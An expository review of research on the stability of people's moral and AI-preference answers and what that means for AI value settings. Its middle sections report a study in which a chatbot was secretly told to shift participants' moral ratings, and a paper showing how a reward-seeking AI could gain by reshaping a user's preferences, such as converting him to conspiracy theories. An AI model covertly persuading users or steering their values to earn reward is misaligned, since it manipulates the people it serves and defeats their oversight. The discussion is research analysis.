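Asking someone a question twice can show that their answer changed, but not which answer they usually give. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) therefore repeated some questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions on the screen and reordered their characteristics to make the repeated pairs harder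 to recognise.

The researchers recruited 30 people for the first experiment and 82 for the second, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers. In the second experiment, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their number of elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight. Three of the six repeated pairs were easy. In one, patient A would gain 20 years and patient B 5, and A also had more dependents and had waited longer. The other three were closer. In one, A would gain 10 years and B 20, but A had a dependent and had waited two years longer.

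Boerstler and colleagues measured *response stability*, the share of times a person gave their most frequent answer to a repeated pair. It averaged at least 99% on the easy pairs and between 86 and 88% on the closer ones, where individuals ranged from 50 to 100%. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, found that 404 people changed their answers about 6 to 20% of the time.

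A stability of 86% sounds better than it is. The lowest possible score is 50%, and even somebody who tossed a coin at each of 20 presentations would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often by luck. A stability of 86% also doesn't mean that two answers agree 86% of the time. Suppose a person picks A with probability 0.86 and B with probability 0.14, independently each time. The two answers differ if the person picks A and then B, or B and then A:

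0.86 × 0.14 + 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.24

This person would contradict their earlier answer about 24% of the time. The rate for the whole group would be nearer 20%, because some people never changed their answers and others changed them often.

Accidental selections explain little of this. In the second experiment, participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and for the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. Hurried answers don't seem to be the cause either, since on the three closer pairs people took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice. For one pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice.

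Answers did tend to be less stable when the decision was close for the person making it. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to each characteristic, then used the weights to score both patients. On the closer pairs, the gap between the two scores had a correlation of 0.43 with stability. This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn a user's values, because the close questions reveal the most about those values but get the least stable answers. An easy question reveals little about how someone weighs life-years against waiting time, since almost any weights lead to the same choice.

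The researchers also trained a statistical model on each session's answers and used the models to predict choices for every possible pair of patients. In the second experiment, models of the same person from two different sessions made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. By this measure, people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, but the comparison somewhat understates their consistency. The models of the same person were each trained on one session, so they contained more noise than the models of different people, which were trained on all of each person's sessions. Even for a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule, the predictions matched on only 88.6% of pairs. Real people fell 9 points below that, which is evidence that many of them weighed the patients differently from one session to the next.

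The samples were small, and no participant was allocating a real kidney. Doctors or patients might give more consistent answers, but the stakes would also be higher. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that 80 to 90% stability may be good enough for choosing a snack but not for allocating an organ.

### Steady groups and changeable people

When psychologists call values stable, they often mean *rank-order stability*. *Value Development During Adolescence* explains this as a tendency for people who care more than others about a value to still care more than others later. Test-retest correlations measure this tendency, and they can be high even when many people change their answers.

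Suppose five users set a slider for tradition at 20, 42, 46, 60 and 80, and a month later all five set it 10 points higher. The correlation between the two sets of answers is 1. But if the system treats anything above 50 as a request for more traditional content, the two users who started at 42 and 46 have changed their instructions.

Random error also moves people across the cutoff, even without a general shift in answers. If answers follow a bell curve centred on the cutoff, a correlation of 0.66 between two occasions means that about 27% of people will switch sides. Even at 0.90, which hardly any of the measures above reached, about 14% will.

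The correlation can also make the steadier of two questions look less steady. In the first two rounds of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's experiment, the correlation was 0.61 for a dilemma about a surgeon who could kill one patient to save five, and 0.74 for one about smothering a crying baby to hide from soldiers. Yet only 8% of people reversed their verdict on the surgeon, against 12% on the baby. Presumably most people firmly opposed the surgeon's act. When nearly everyone gives a similar rating, small changes are enough to reorder people's ratings and lower the correlation, even if few people change sides.

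Averages can hide even more differences in individuals' answers than correlations do. Israeli students filled in two different questionnaires about Schwartz's ten values, according to the chapter published by the European Social Survey. The group's average ratings of the ten values correlated at 0.95 across the questionnaires, but for any one value, individuals' two scores correlated at between 0.44 and 0.70. A company could survey its users every year, find the same averages each time, and still be acting on many settings that those users would now choose differently.

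A system with a personal setting acts on the user's own number, so that user's rank among other users is irrelevant. Boerstler and colleagues make the related point that pooling many people's answers smooths out individual wavering but may not suit a tool meant to follow one person's values. If a system weighs values against each other, the order of one person's values also has to stay the same. Suppose a user's average answers are 60 for tradition and 50 for security, each with a standard error of 12 points. If the errors are independent, this user will put security above tradition more than a quarter of the time. A published correlation can't show which users reverse their order most often. In the kidney experiment, some people answered a question the same way every time, while others gave each answer equally often.

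## How to tell a change of mind from noise

Suppose a user sets a slider for tradition to 50 in March and to 75 in April. The change may be an *error*, if the user's view stayed the same and the two answers varied randomly around it. It may be a *considered revision*, if the user thought again and would stand by the new answer. It may also be the result of *influence*, if a person or system pushed the user towards an answer they would not otherwise have given. An AI system should ignore an error and follow a revision. If the system itself influenced the user, following the new answer would let it choose its own instructions.

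A change can be both influence and revision, as when a friend's good argument causes it and the user endorses it on reflection.

### What a third answer adds

An error in one answer doesn't affect the next, while a real change carries over. A third answer can therefore help show whether a difference between the first two was an error or a real change. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, used this to compare two accounts of why survey answers change. In the first, each person has a fixed baseline, and every answer is that baseline plus a new error. In the second, each answer starts from the previous one, so changes last.

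Noise and lasting change predict different correlations. Suppose consecutive answers correlate at 0.66. If people's answers vary around fixed baselines, the first and third answers should also correlate at 0.66, because the extra time makes no difference. If changes last, the correlation should fall over time, and in the simplest version it would be 0.66², or 0.44, between the first and third answers.

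Vaisey and Kiley tested 183 questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey that had interviewed three groups of people three times each, about two years apart. Of the resulting 536 sets of answers, 71% were better explained by fixed baselines and 16% by lasting change, and the rest were inconclusive. Lasting change was most common for religious behaviour such as going to church. They conclude that researchers should assume a change in someone's survey answer is temporary.

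That is a sensible starting assumption for a value setting too, but the method can't show how many people changed for good, and a few who did could go unnoticed among many who wavered. Four years is also a short time. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from longer surveys that attitudes and values do change after major life transitions.

The method also works much better for groups than for one user. For the user with the tradition slider, the best guess for the next answer is 75 if they changed their mind and 62.5, the average of their first two answers, if they didn't. These guesses are only 12.5 points apart, and a single answer in the earlier example had a standard error of about 12 points, so a third answer would seldom show which is right. Even a long series of answers near 75 wouldn't show whether the user had reconsidered or someone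 had influenced them, because both kinds of change can last.

### Four patterns in the kidney experiment

Keswani and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to separate moral change from noise, in a larger follow-up to Boerstler and colleagues' kidney experiment. They recruited 1,410 people for five sessions, up to three days apart, and analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Most people dropped out, and those who stayed were probably more careful than average, so the results may understate how often people change their answers.

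As before, participants made 60 choices in each session. Each patient was now described by eight features, including past violent crimes, and the six repeated comparisons appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two others, each patient was better on two features and the two were equal on the other four. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient.

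The researchers measured two kinds of stability. The first, response stability, is the share of a person's answers that match their usual one. The researchers calculated it as Boerstler and colleagues had, although a sentence in the paper mistakenly describes it as the share that differ. Average instability across the six comparisons ranged from about 6% to 20% and was lowest for the two easy ones.

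*Model stability* measures whether a person seems to weigh the features in the same way from one session to the next. As in the earlier experiment, the researchers compared the predictions of models trained on different sessions, but they also corrected for agreement by chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

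Keswani and colleagues argue that the changed answers were more than random noise. People changed their answers more often when a comparison was hard for them, when they relied on more features and, to a modest degree, when they took longer. But noise would also produce more changes on hard comparisons. As before, the researchers judged difficulty by scoring both patients with the participant's own weights, and they assumed that

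ln(probability of choosing A ÷ probability of choosing B) = score of A − score of B.

A person whose weights never change picks A 88% of the time when A's score is higher by 2, and half the time when the scores are equal. The link with difficulty therefore can't show that anybody's values changed.

The timing of the sessions is better evidence. Model stability was lower when more time had passed between two sessions, with a correlation of −0.12. If the differences came only from errors, sessions a week apart should agree as well as sessions two days apart. The effect is small, but it suggests that some people changed how they weighed the patients.

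The researchers divided participants at the median of each measure, so "stable" in the table only means more stable than the median participant.

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Models across sessions | People | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with more features |
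| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change in the weights |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features, but changed their weights considerably |

The evidence for the last mechanism is weaker than it looks. The total shift in this group's weights had a correlation of 0.74 with the number of sessions, but that total is a sum of squared changes from one session to the next, so it could only rise with more sessions. Estimates based on 60 choices also contain error, so they would shift somewhat between sessions even if a person's weights stayed the same.

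Each pattern has at least two explanations that call for different responses. People who came to rely on one feature may have been tired, in which case a system should prefer their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should prefer the later ones. People who kept using many features may not have formed a view yet, and a system should keep asking them. Or they may have a complicated view that they apply unevenly, in which case it could follow their current answers while pointing out the contradictions. Keswani and colleagues admit that choices alone, even repeated over several sessions, can't show why a person changed, so they call for methods that also collect people's reasons.

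The patterns also affected how well AI models could predict people's choices. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's answers, the error rate was on average 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The gap was only 5 percentage points for a single language model, GPT-2, trained on everyone's answers, but it made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

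Some of the extra error is unavoidable because no model can predict the random part of an answer. But for the least stable group, predictions also got worse the more questions people had answered since the training session. This decline was statistically significant for models trained on three of the four sessions tested, and narrowly missed significance for the fourth. Random errors would not cause it if they stayed equally common. The decline is therefore a further sign that some people's weighing had drifted, though it doesn't show whether they would have defended the new weights.

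### A chatbot that shifted moral ratings

An experiment can show influence more directly, because the researcher decides who gets pushed and in which direction. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated eight short scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. For four scenarios, the researchers told the chatbot to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5 without revealing this aim. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the participants rated the scenarios once more.

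| Condition | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The scale from 1 to 9 spans eight points, so the shifts two weeks later were 8% of its length towards leniency and 19% towards strictness, or 8 and 19 points on a slider from 0 to 100. An AI system could hardly recognize such shifts in one user's answers, because errors of that size are common.

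The immediate effect is fairly convincing, but its cause is less clear. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and five minutes of thinking about both sides might move them there without any persuasion. The neutral chats can't rule this out because they didn't cover the scenario. A better comparison would be a chatbot that discusses the scenario without favouring a direction, or one that pushes ratings away from the middle.

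The lasting effect is less certain. Extreme ratings tend to become more moderate when people rate again, because the errors that helped make them extreme don't repeat. Teng and colleagues checked for this by comparing the persuaded ratings with control ratings that started on the same side of 5. The control ratings did not change significantly after the five-minute chat, but the high ones had fallen two weeks later, so some of the drop in the leniency condition would probably have happened anyway. The strictness condition had only 26 people, because the others had rated none of the relevant scenarios low enough.

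The title's claim about "human moral values" also goes further than the data. The researchers chose moderately immoral scenarios, and people in a pilot study had only low to middling confidence in their judgments of them, averaging between about 3.6 and 5.5 on a nine-point scale. Firmer convictions may be harder to change. Participants' views on how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved changed little and inconsistently, which would be surprising if their underlying values had changed. Participants also rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take to mean that people didn't notice the persuasion. But someone can notice an attempt to persuade and still rate the chatbot the same.

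The persuasive chatbot's instructions described it as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" that asks people for their reasons and offers new considerations. A designer who wanted to help users reflect on their settings might write very similar instructions. If a user moved a slider after such a conversation, we might not be able to tell from the user's reasons alone whether the coach had helped them think or steered them.

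### When the system shapes the values it follows

An AI system can end up persuading people without being told to. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show how a system rewarded for satisfying users can earn more by changing what they want. In their example, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. Showing him one would score −100 by his current values, but it would also turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would score each further one at 100. Over three steps, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes this total, scoring each step by the values Bob holds at the time, will therefore convert him, and he will be pleased with it afterwards.

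Judging everything by Bob's original values prevents this, but only if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he starts out believing them, the system will act to keep him a believer and to draw him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Retraining the system on his new answers may not help, because someone the system has kept in one state may ask for more of the same.

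A user might set a feed's tradition slider to 0.5, see more posts about tradition, come to care about it more and raise the slider to 0.75. The feed would then show even more such posts. The user may have discovered a real interest or may have absorbed what the feed kept showing them, but the record of settings would be the same in both cases.

Carroll and colleagues say a system influences someone if their values develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. A company could estimate this by randomly giving some users an unpersonalized feed and comparing how the two groups' answers change. That would show the average influence, but not whether a particular user would have moved the slider anyway. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a feed, which has to show posts in some order.

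Even with perfect knowledge of how people's values change, a system would need a rule for choosing which values to follow. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either allows unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. Their most cautious proposal lets a system act only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would find the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing, which rules out acting in Bob's case.

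Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude in *Constructive Alignment* that designers should judge a system by how it changes people's preferences as well as by how well it satisfies them. They want changes that are coherent, that people endorse on reflection and that stay within limits on manipulation. These aims are reasonable, but someone still has to decide which influences count as manipulation.

### Which answer the system should follow

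The simplest rule is to follow the latest answer. This respects the user's present wishes and suits someone who has returned to the menu on purpose, since a deliberate edit is better evidence of a changed mind than a different answer to a repeated survey question. But an assistant that follows this rule will also act on slips and on answers the user was pushed into giving. The rule also prevents users from binding themselves in advance. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Under this rule the assistant orders the food, although she made the first request to prevent that.

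Averaging old and new answers reduces random error but responds slowly to real change. A common method is the moving average:

new setting = (1 − λ) × old setting + λ × new answer

λ is the weight given to the newest answer, so a λ of 1 means the setting follows the latest answer alone. Suppose each answer has a standard error of 11.7 points, as in the earlier example, and a user's view moves from 50 to 75 and stays there. The table shows the typical random error in the setting after many answers, and how far the setting would still be from 75, on average, after three answers at the new level.

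| λ | Typical random error, in points | Points still to go after three answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 18.2 |

No value of λ is best for both a user who wavers and one who has changed their mind. The average of a user's answers may also be a setting they would reject. For example, someone who first values their own life far above a stranger's, and later far below it, has never asked for the two to be weighted equally.

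A slow average can cause further trouble if the system also influences the user. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated people whose assistants follow a moving average of their past values. Each person adapts to a changing society, while the assistant pulls them back towards the average. In the simplest case, with one person and steady social change, the person's distance behind society is

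lag = (*v* ÷ *w*) × (1 + α ÷ λ),

where *v* is the speed of social change, *w* is how readily the person adapts, and α is the strength of the assistant's pull. At the simulation's standard settings, α and λ are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. The person may not notice, because the assistant stays close to their own values while both fall behind.

This result comes from a model in which Tomašev and colleagues assumed the pull instead of measuring it. They also assumed that people do best when their values fit their surroundings, so falling behind counts as a loss by definition, and someone who resists a bad social trend would look maladapted. The simulation does show why a designer can't choose λ based on noise alone.

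A third rule is to follow the answer that the user gave after the most reflection. Economists have tested something similar with choices between lotteries. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules of rational choice they wanted to follow, then showed them where their choices had broken those rules. Many revised their choices to follow the rules. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) let people reconsider inconsistent choices, hoping to get closer to what they really preferred.

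However, reflection doesn't settle every conflict. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data for each of the six rules separately. For only two rules did they find good evidence that people treated violations as mistakes. One is transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The other says that irrelevant alternatives should not affect a choice, a rule people break when decoys sway them. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, though the effects were smaller. Bayle and colleagues suspect that the other rules are too complicated for people to see a violation even when it is pointed out. Conflicts between moral values may be harder still to settle, because people often have no agreed rule for deciding which answer was the mistake.

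The remaining option is to ask again, by showing the user both answers and asking which one they stand by and what changed. This is more informative than repeating the question, which adds another noisy answer. A user who says "I dragged it too far" has identified an error, while one who says "I've become a parent" has given a reason that the system can act on. The question should not suggest which answer is better because, as Kanwal and Tran point out, asking about a preference can help to form it.

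Asking again is the best of these rules for separating errors from revisions, but it is much worse at detecting the system's influence. The converted Bob would confirm his new preference every time and could probably explain it. A better check is to compare the user's present answer with one they gave before the system began to act on their settings, since the system can't have shaped the earlier answer. If Bob's two answers differ greatly, the designer has a reason to look at what the system has been showing him, though the difference doesn't show that the old answer was right.

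## Whether stated priorities predict what people choose

Suppose a user rates honesty 90 out of 100 in both March and April, whichever control and label are used, but then prefers flattering answers to honest ones nearly every time. Premise 5 fails even though the rating is stable, because the rating doesn't match what the user chooses in particular cases.

To test whether stated priorities predict choices, researchers need people who state their priorities first and then judge many concrete options. The public dataset PRISM provides this for AI answers, though most of its priorities are qualities such as helpfulness, not moral values. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, as they describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Before talking to any model, participants marked on a line how strongly they agreed that an AI's answers should be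 factual, safe, creative and so on. The researchers stored each mark as a number from 0 to 100 but didn't show participants the number.

Most participants then held about six conversations, some about their values, some about controversial subjects, and the rest about anything they chose. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a line from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Afterwards, participants rated how much each quality had mattered in choosing the best answer. These importance ratings correlated only weakly with the priorities participants had stated at the start.

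Kirk and colleagues call the ratings of answers "contextual" rather than "revealed" preferences because economists need further assumptions to infer revealed preferences from choices. One common assumption is that people choose what they want most. That assumption is in dispute when somebody's choices contradict their stated values.

### When almost everything is important

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used the dataset to test whether people who give a quality high priority also reward it more. The study covered 1,396 participants, who had rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. It compared answers only within a conversation, so the person and the prompt were always the same.

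Participants rated most priorities highly. Helpfulness averaged 89.6, factuality 88.7, fluency 86.8, safety 80.5, covering several viewpoints 76.0 and creativity 69.8. Reflecting the participant's own values or culture averaged 54.2, and its ratings varied widely. The standard deviation for helpfulness was 14.3, so a score one standard deviation above the average would be 104, beyond the scale's maximum of 100. The scale could therefore separate people who cared less than most about helpfulness, but it had little room to separate those who cared more.

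Chen and colleagues therefore used relative scores. For each person, they subtracted the average of that person's seven ratings and divided by the standard deviation of those ratings:

relative priority = (rating − own average) ÷ own standard deviation

Suppose a participant whose ratings average 95, with a standard deviation of 5, rates helpfulness 100. Another, whose ratings average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, rates it 70. Both get a relative priority of 1 because each rated helpfulness one standard deviation above their own average.

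The conversion removes differences in how people use the scale, but also discards any real difference in how much they care overall. It magnifies small gaps too. Five points on the line count as much for the first participant as 20 do for the second, even though people misplace a known answer on such a line by about 3 or 4 points on average. Another 33 participants gave all seven qualities the same rating, so they had no relative priorities and the researchers left them out of this part of the analysis.

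### Three ways to measure the same quality

Chen and colleagues tested whether people who value safety favor safe answers. This required judging how safe each answer was, and they got a different result with each of the three methods they used.

The first way was to pick one feature of the text for each quality. For safety, they counted cautious phrases such as advice to be careful or to consult a professional. For helpfulness, they used a language model to measure how similar the answer was in meaning to the prompt. They then estimated how many rating points an answer gained when it had one standard deviation more of the feature than its rivals, and let this weight depend on the person's relative priority:

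weight on the feature = average weight + γ × relative priority

If γ is zero, a person's stated priority does not predict what they reward. For helpfulness, γ was 0.69. An answer one standard deviation closer to the prompt gained 3.69 points on average, and would have gained about 4.4 points from a participant with a relative priority of 1 for helpfulness. This was the clearest link of the seven, but it could still be chance after correction for testing seven qualities. It held up when the researchers used the original ratings instead of relative ones. Across all seven qualities, γ averaged 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25.

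This evidence counts only weakly against premise 5, because the text features were poor measures of the qualities they stood for. The number of cautious phrases in an answer was almost unrelated to how safe participants said it was, and its closeness to the prompt was only weakly related to how helpful they found it. A count of cautious phrases would therefore not reveal a participant's real preference for safe answers.

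The second way therefore combined 12 text features, including length, lists and refusals, into one score per quality. The researchers chose the combination that best matched what participants had reported perceiving in their preferred answers. The third way gave each answer the average score that other participants had given to the model that wrote it, regardless of what the answer said. For example, an answer counted as safe if it came from a model that other people found safe.

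The table shows γ for each quality, in rating points, from an analysis that included all three measures at once. A dagger (†) marks figures more than twice their standard error, which would rarely happen by chance.

| Quality | One text feature | Combined text features | Other people's view of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.50† |
| Fluency | −0.20 | 0.28 | 1.43† |
| Several viewpoints | −0.19 | 0.35 | 0.94† |
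| Safety | 0.32 | 0.63† | 0.88† |
| Factuality | −0.36 | 0.15 | 0.71† |
| Creativity | −0.07 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Reflects my values | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.00 | 0.33† | 0.85† |

With the third measure, people's priorities do agree with their ratings. Participants who stressed helpfulness gave relatively higher ratings to models that others had found helpful. This link is specific to the quality that the person named. Models that scored well on one quality tended to score well on all of them, so Chen and colleagues tested whether general quality explained the link by pairing each priority with a different quality, such as safety with creativity. The average γ fell from 0.93 (when they tested the third measure alone) to −0.06.

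It is also small. The effects in the table are mostly below one point, while in half of the conversations the best and worst answers were at least 52 points apart. The third measure gives every answer from a model the same score, so it shows that people's priorities predict which *models* they like, but it can't show that they predict which of two answers from one model a person will prefer. Predicting that preference is closer to what a setting inside a single chatbot has to do.

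The last quality in the table is the closest to a moral value setting, and its γ was indistinguishable from zero on all three measures. The third measure suits this quality badly, because a model that reflects other participants' values may not reflect those of a participant who disagrees with them, so their ratings are weak evidence. We can't tell from the data whether people's stated priority for this quality fails to predict their choices or whether the quality was measured poorly.

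### The quality that the survey left out

Answer length had the most influence on ratings, though the survey had never mentioned it. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals gained 5.56 points, more than for any of the seven features that Chen and colleagues had matched to the survey. PRISM's researchers had told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so a longer answer often had only an extra sentence. People might not reward length in the same way if the answers filled a page.

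People's relative priorities did not detectably predict how much they rewarded length, but their written comments did. After each conversation, participants described what had been good or bad about it, and Chen and colleagues searched these comments for requests for shorter or longer answers. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. The link remained when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so people weren't merely explaining a rating they had just given.

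The search rules were crude. An independent coder read a sample of the comments and found that about a quarter of the requests the rules had flagged were false alarms, and that the rules had missed roughly four in five of the real ones. A link showed up despite these errors, which is encouraging for designers who can ask about something the user can see, as in "Should answers be shorter?" If they ask "How important is creativity?", the system still has to work out which texts the user would call creative. Moral values mostly raise the same problem, since a slider for loyalty still needs a person or model to decide which answers are loyal.

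The reasons people gave for individual choices also closely matched their ratings of the chosen answer on the same quality, but were only weakly related to the answer's measurable features. A participant who reports choosing an answer because it was informative may honestly have found it so, without knowing that this impression was correlated with the answer's length.

### Predicting the next choice

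A weak average link might still help a system guess what a particular person will prefer. Chen and colleagues tested this on conversations they had held back from the analysis. They started with a statistical model of what participants in general reward, which ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. They then added different kinds of personal information.

| Information added | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
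|---|---|---|
| Stated priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Stated priorities, linked to others' views of the models | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Feature weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| The person's liking for particular models | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| The person's comments on length and formatting | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
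| A better general model, with no personal information | 1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

The most useful personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or 13 more correct pairs in every 10,000. A better model of people in general raised it by more than eight times as much.

These results count against stated priorities, and almost as much against having a system learn from what people do instead. Weights learned from a person's own ratings were no better than the importance scales at predicting which answer would win, though both slightly improved predictions of the size of a rating. In six direct comparisons, learning from behavior was reliably better than asking people in only one, mainly because the stated priorities in that comparison had made predictions worse.

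Despite this failure, people do seem to want different things. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight on length had an average of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17 between people, on a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings. If those weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers, but it is hard to identify who those people are. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the feature weights separately for each half, the two sets correlated at only 0.02 on average. Simulations showed that correlations this low are expected with so few conversations, even when people really differ. With hundreds of ratings per person, the result could be quite different.

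*LiteraryTaste* (Chung and colleagues, 2025), a smaller project that Chen and colleagues discuss, collected more choices from each person. In it, 60 readers described their reading preferences and then chose between 100 pairs of creative texts. Their descriptions were also of limited use for modelling their choices.

### The same people two years later

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the original participants in September 2025 to talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a small open model from Meta. The second was the same model, further trained on the ratings of all PRISM participants together. The third had the same kind of training but also learned separately from each user's own 2023 ratings. The fourth had no extra training and worked from a written description of the user.

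When participants saw one answer from each of the four models, they picked the individually trained model 31.8% of the time, the model trained on everybody's ratings 28.5%, the untrained model 22.0%, and the model with the written description 17.7%. After longer conversations, participants rated the individually trained model 5.8 points above the untrained one on a 100-point scale, and the model trained on everybody's ratings 4.3 points above it. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from learning what people in general like. The remaining 1.5 points were statistically significant, but the two trained models were too close to separate in the participants' rankings.

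The poor result for written descriptions is weak evidence against stated preferences, because half of the descriptions contained only demographic facts such as age and employment. The other half mixed those facts with a summary of the user's stated wishes and past ratings. The model with a description also wrote the shortest answers, and much of its disadvantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for length. A larger or newer model might make better use of the same description.

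PRISM-X also measured whether stated preferences were stable over time. In 2023, participants wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. Two years later, Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences, although their use of AI had grown greatly. When asked to edit the text until it was right, 47% made changes, usually small ones.

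Participants had their old answer in front of them, so the 92% is not a test-retest figure. It is much easier to approve a reasonable paragraph than to write the same one again from scratch. The figure also doesn't cover the importance scales. The follow-up asked again how important personalization was, but it used the written instructions to compare stated preferences over time, and Chen and colleagues note that the stability of the seven priorities remains untested.

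### Past choices against written instructions

The PRISM studies relied on a guess about how a stated priority should translate into a preference for one answer over another. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) used an AI agent to make that translation, and the result affected how much money participants received. The analysis covers 267 American adults, who first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose on their behalf. They could look at their earlier choices while writing. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs themselves.

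The researchers gave one Claude Opus 4.5 agent a person's first 13 choices and gave another only the person's written instructions. The first agent matched 74% of the person's new choices, and the second matched 71%. An agent that knew nothing about the person matched 65%, because some lotteries are better than others for nearly everyone. The choices therefore added 9 percentage points and the instructions added 6, a difference of less than half a decision in a set of 13.

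Two past choices predicted what people chose as well as the instructions did, if those past choices came from the harder or more revealing questions. Most people answer the easy questions alike, so two choices from those did not predict as well.

Ellis and Huang argue that the instructions fell short mainly because people struggle to put their preferences into words. Their best evidence comes from instructions that Claude wrote based on a person's 13 choices. An agent that saw only those instructions matched 73% of the new choices, so written instructions can evidently convey the information. The participants' own instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's, and were more likely to mention the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning than the expected value.

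The averages hide differences between people. Past choices worked better for 46% of people, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. Users were bad at judging which to rely on. Leaving out the ties, 56% handed their decisions to the agent that served them better, which is not reliably more than the 50% expected from guessing. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

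This evidence concerns money and free text, not moral priorities and sliders. A person's attitude to risk is fairly simple, and a short paragraph can describe it reasonably well. Both agents did worse when participants' attitudes were less simple, meaning that their first choices violated the standard economic theory of risk in well-known ways, and the performance of the agent with instructions fell further. If moral priorities are more complicated still, people might find them even harder to write down. A slider avoids the writing but reduces the preference to a single number. The experiment also showed participants a list of their own past decisions while they wrote, which a settings page rarely does.

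### What people think they weighed

The kidney experiment by Keswani and colleagues, in which participants repeatedly chose between two patients, comes closer to testing moral values. The 132 people who finished all five sessions rated how strongly each of the eight features had influenced them, on a seven-point scale from strongly against a patient to strongly in favour. They also ranked the features and could describe their strategy in words. In a small comparison, the researchers checked these reports against weights learned from each person's choices.

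Surprisingly, the gap between the scores people reported and the weights learned from their choices was largest among participants who had answered the repeated comparisons most consistently. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people based their decisions on very few features but later reported that many had mattered.

An invented example shows how this could happen without dishonesty. Suppose the years of life a patient would gain carry 70% of the weight in someone's choices. Afterwards, this person gives life-years the top score of 3, four other features a 2 each, and the remaining three a 1 each. The scores add up to 14, so life-years account for 21% of the total. The person has correctly ranked life-years first, but a system that used the scores as weights would give them less than a third of the influence they had on the person's choices.

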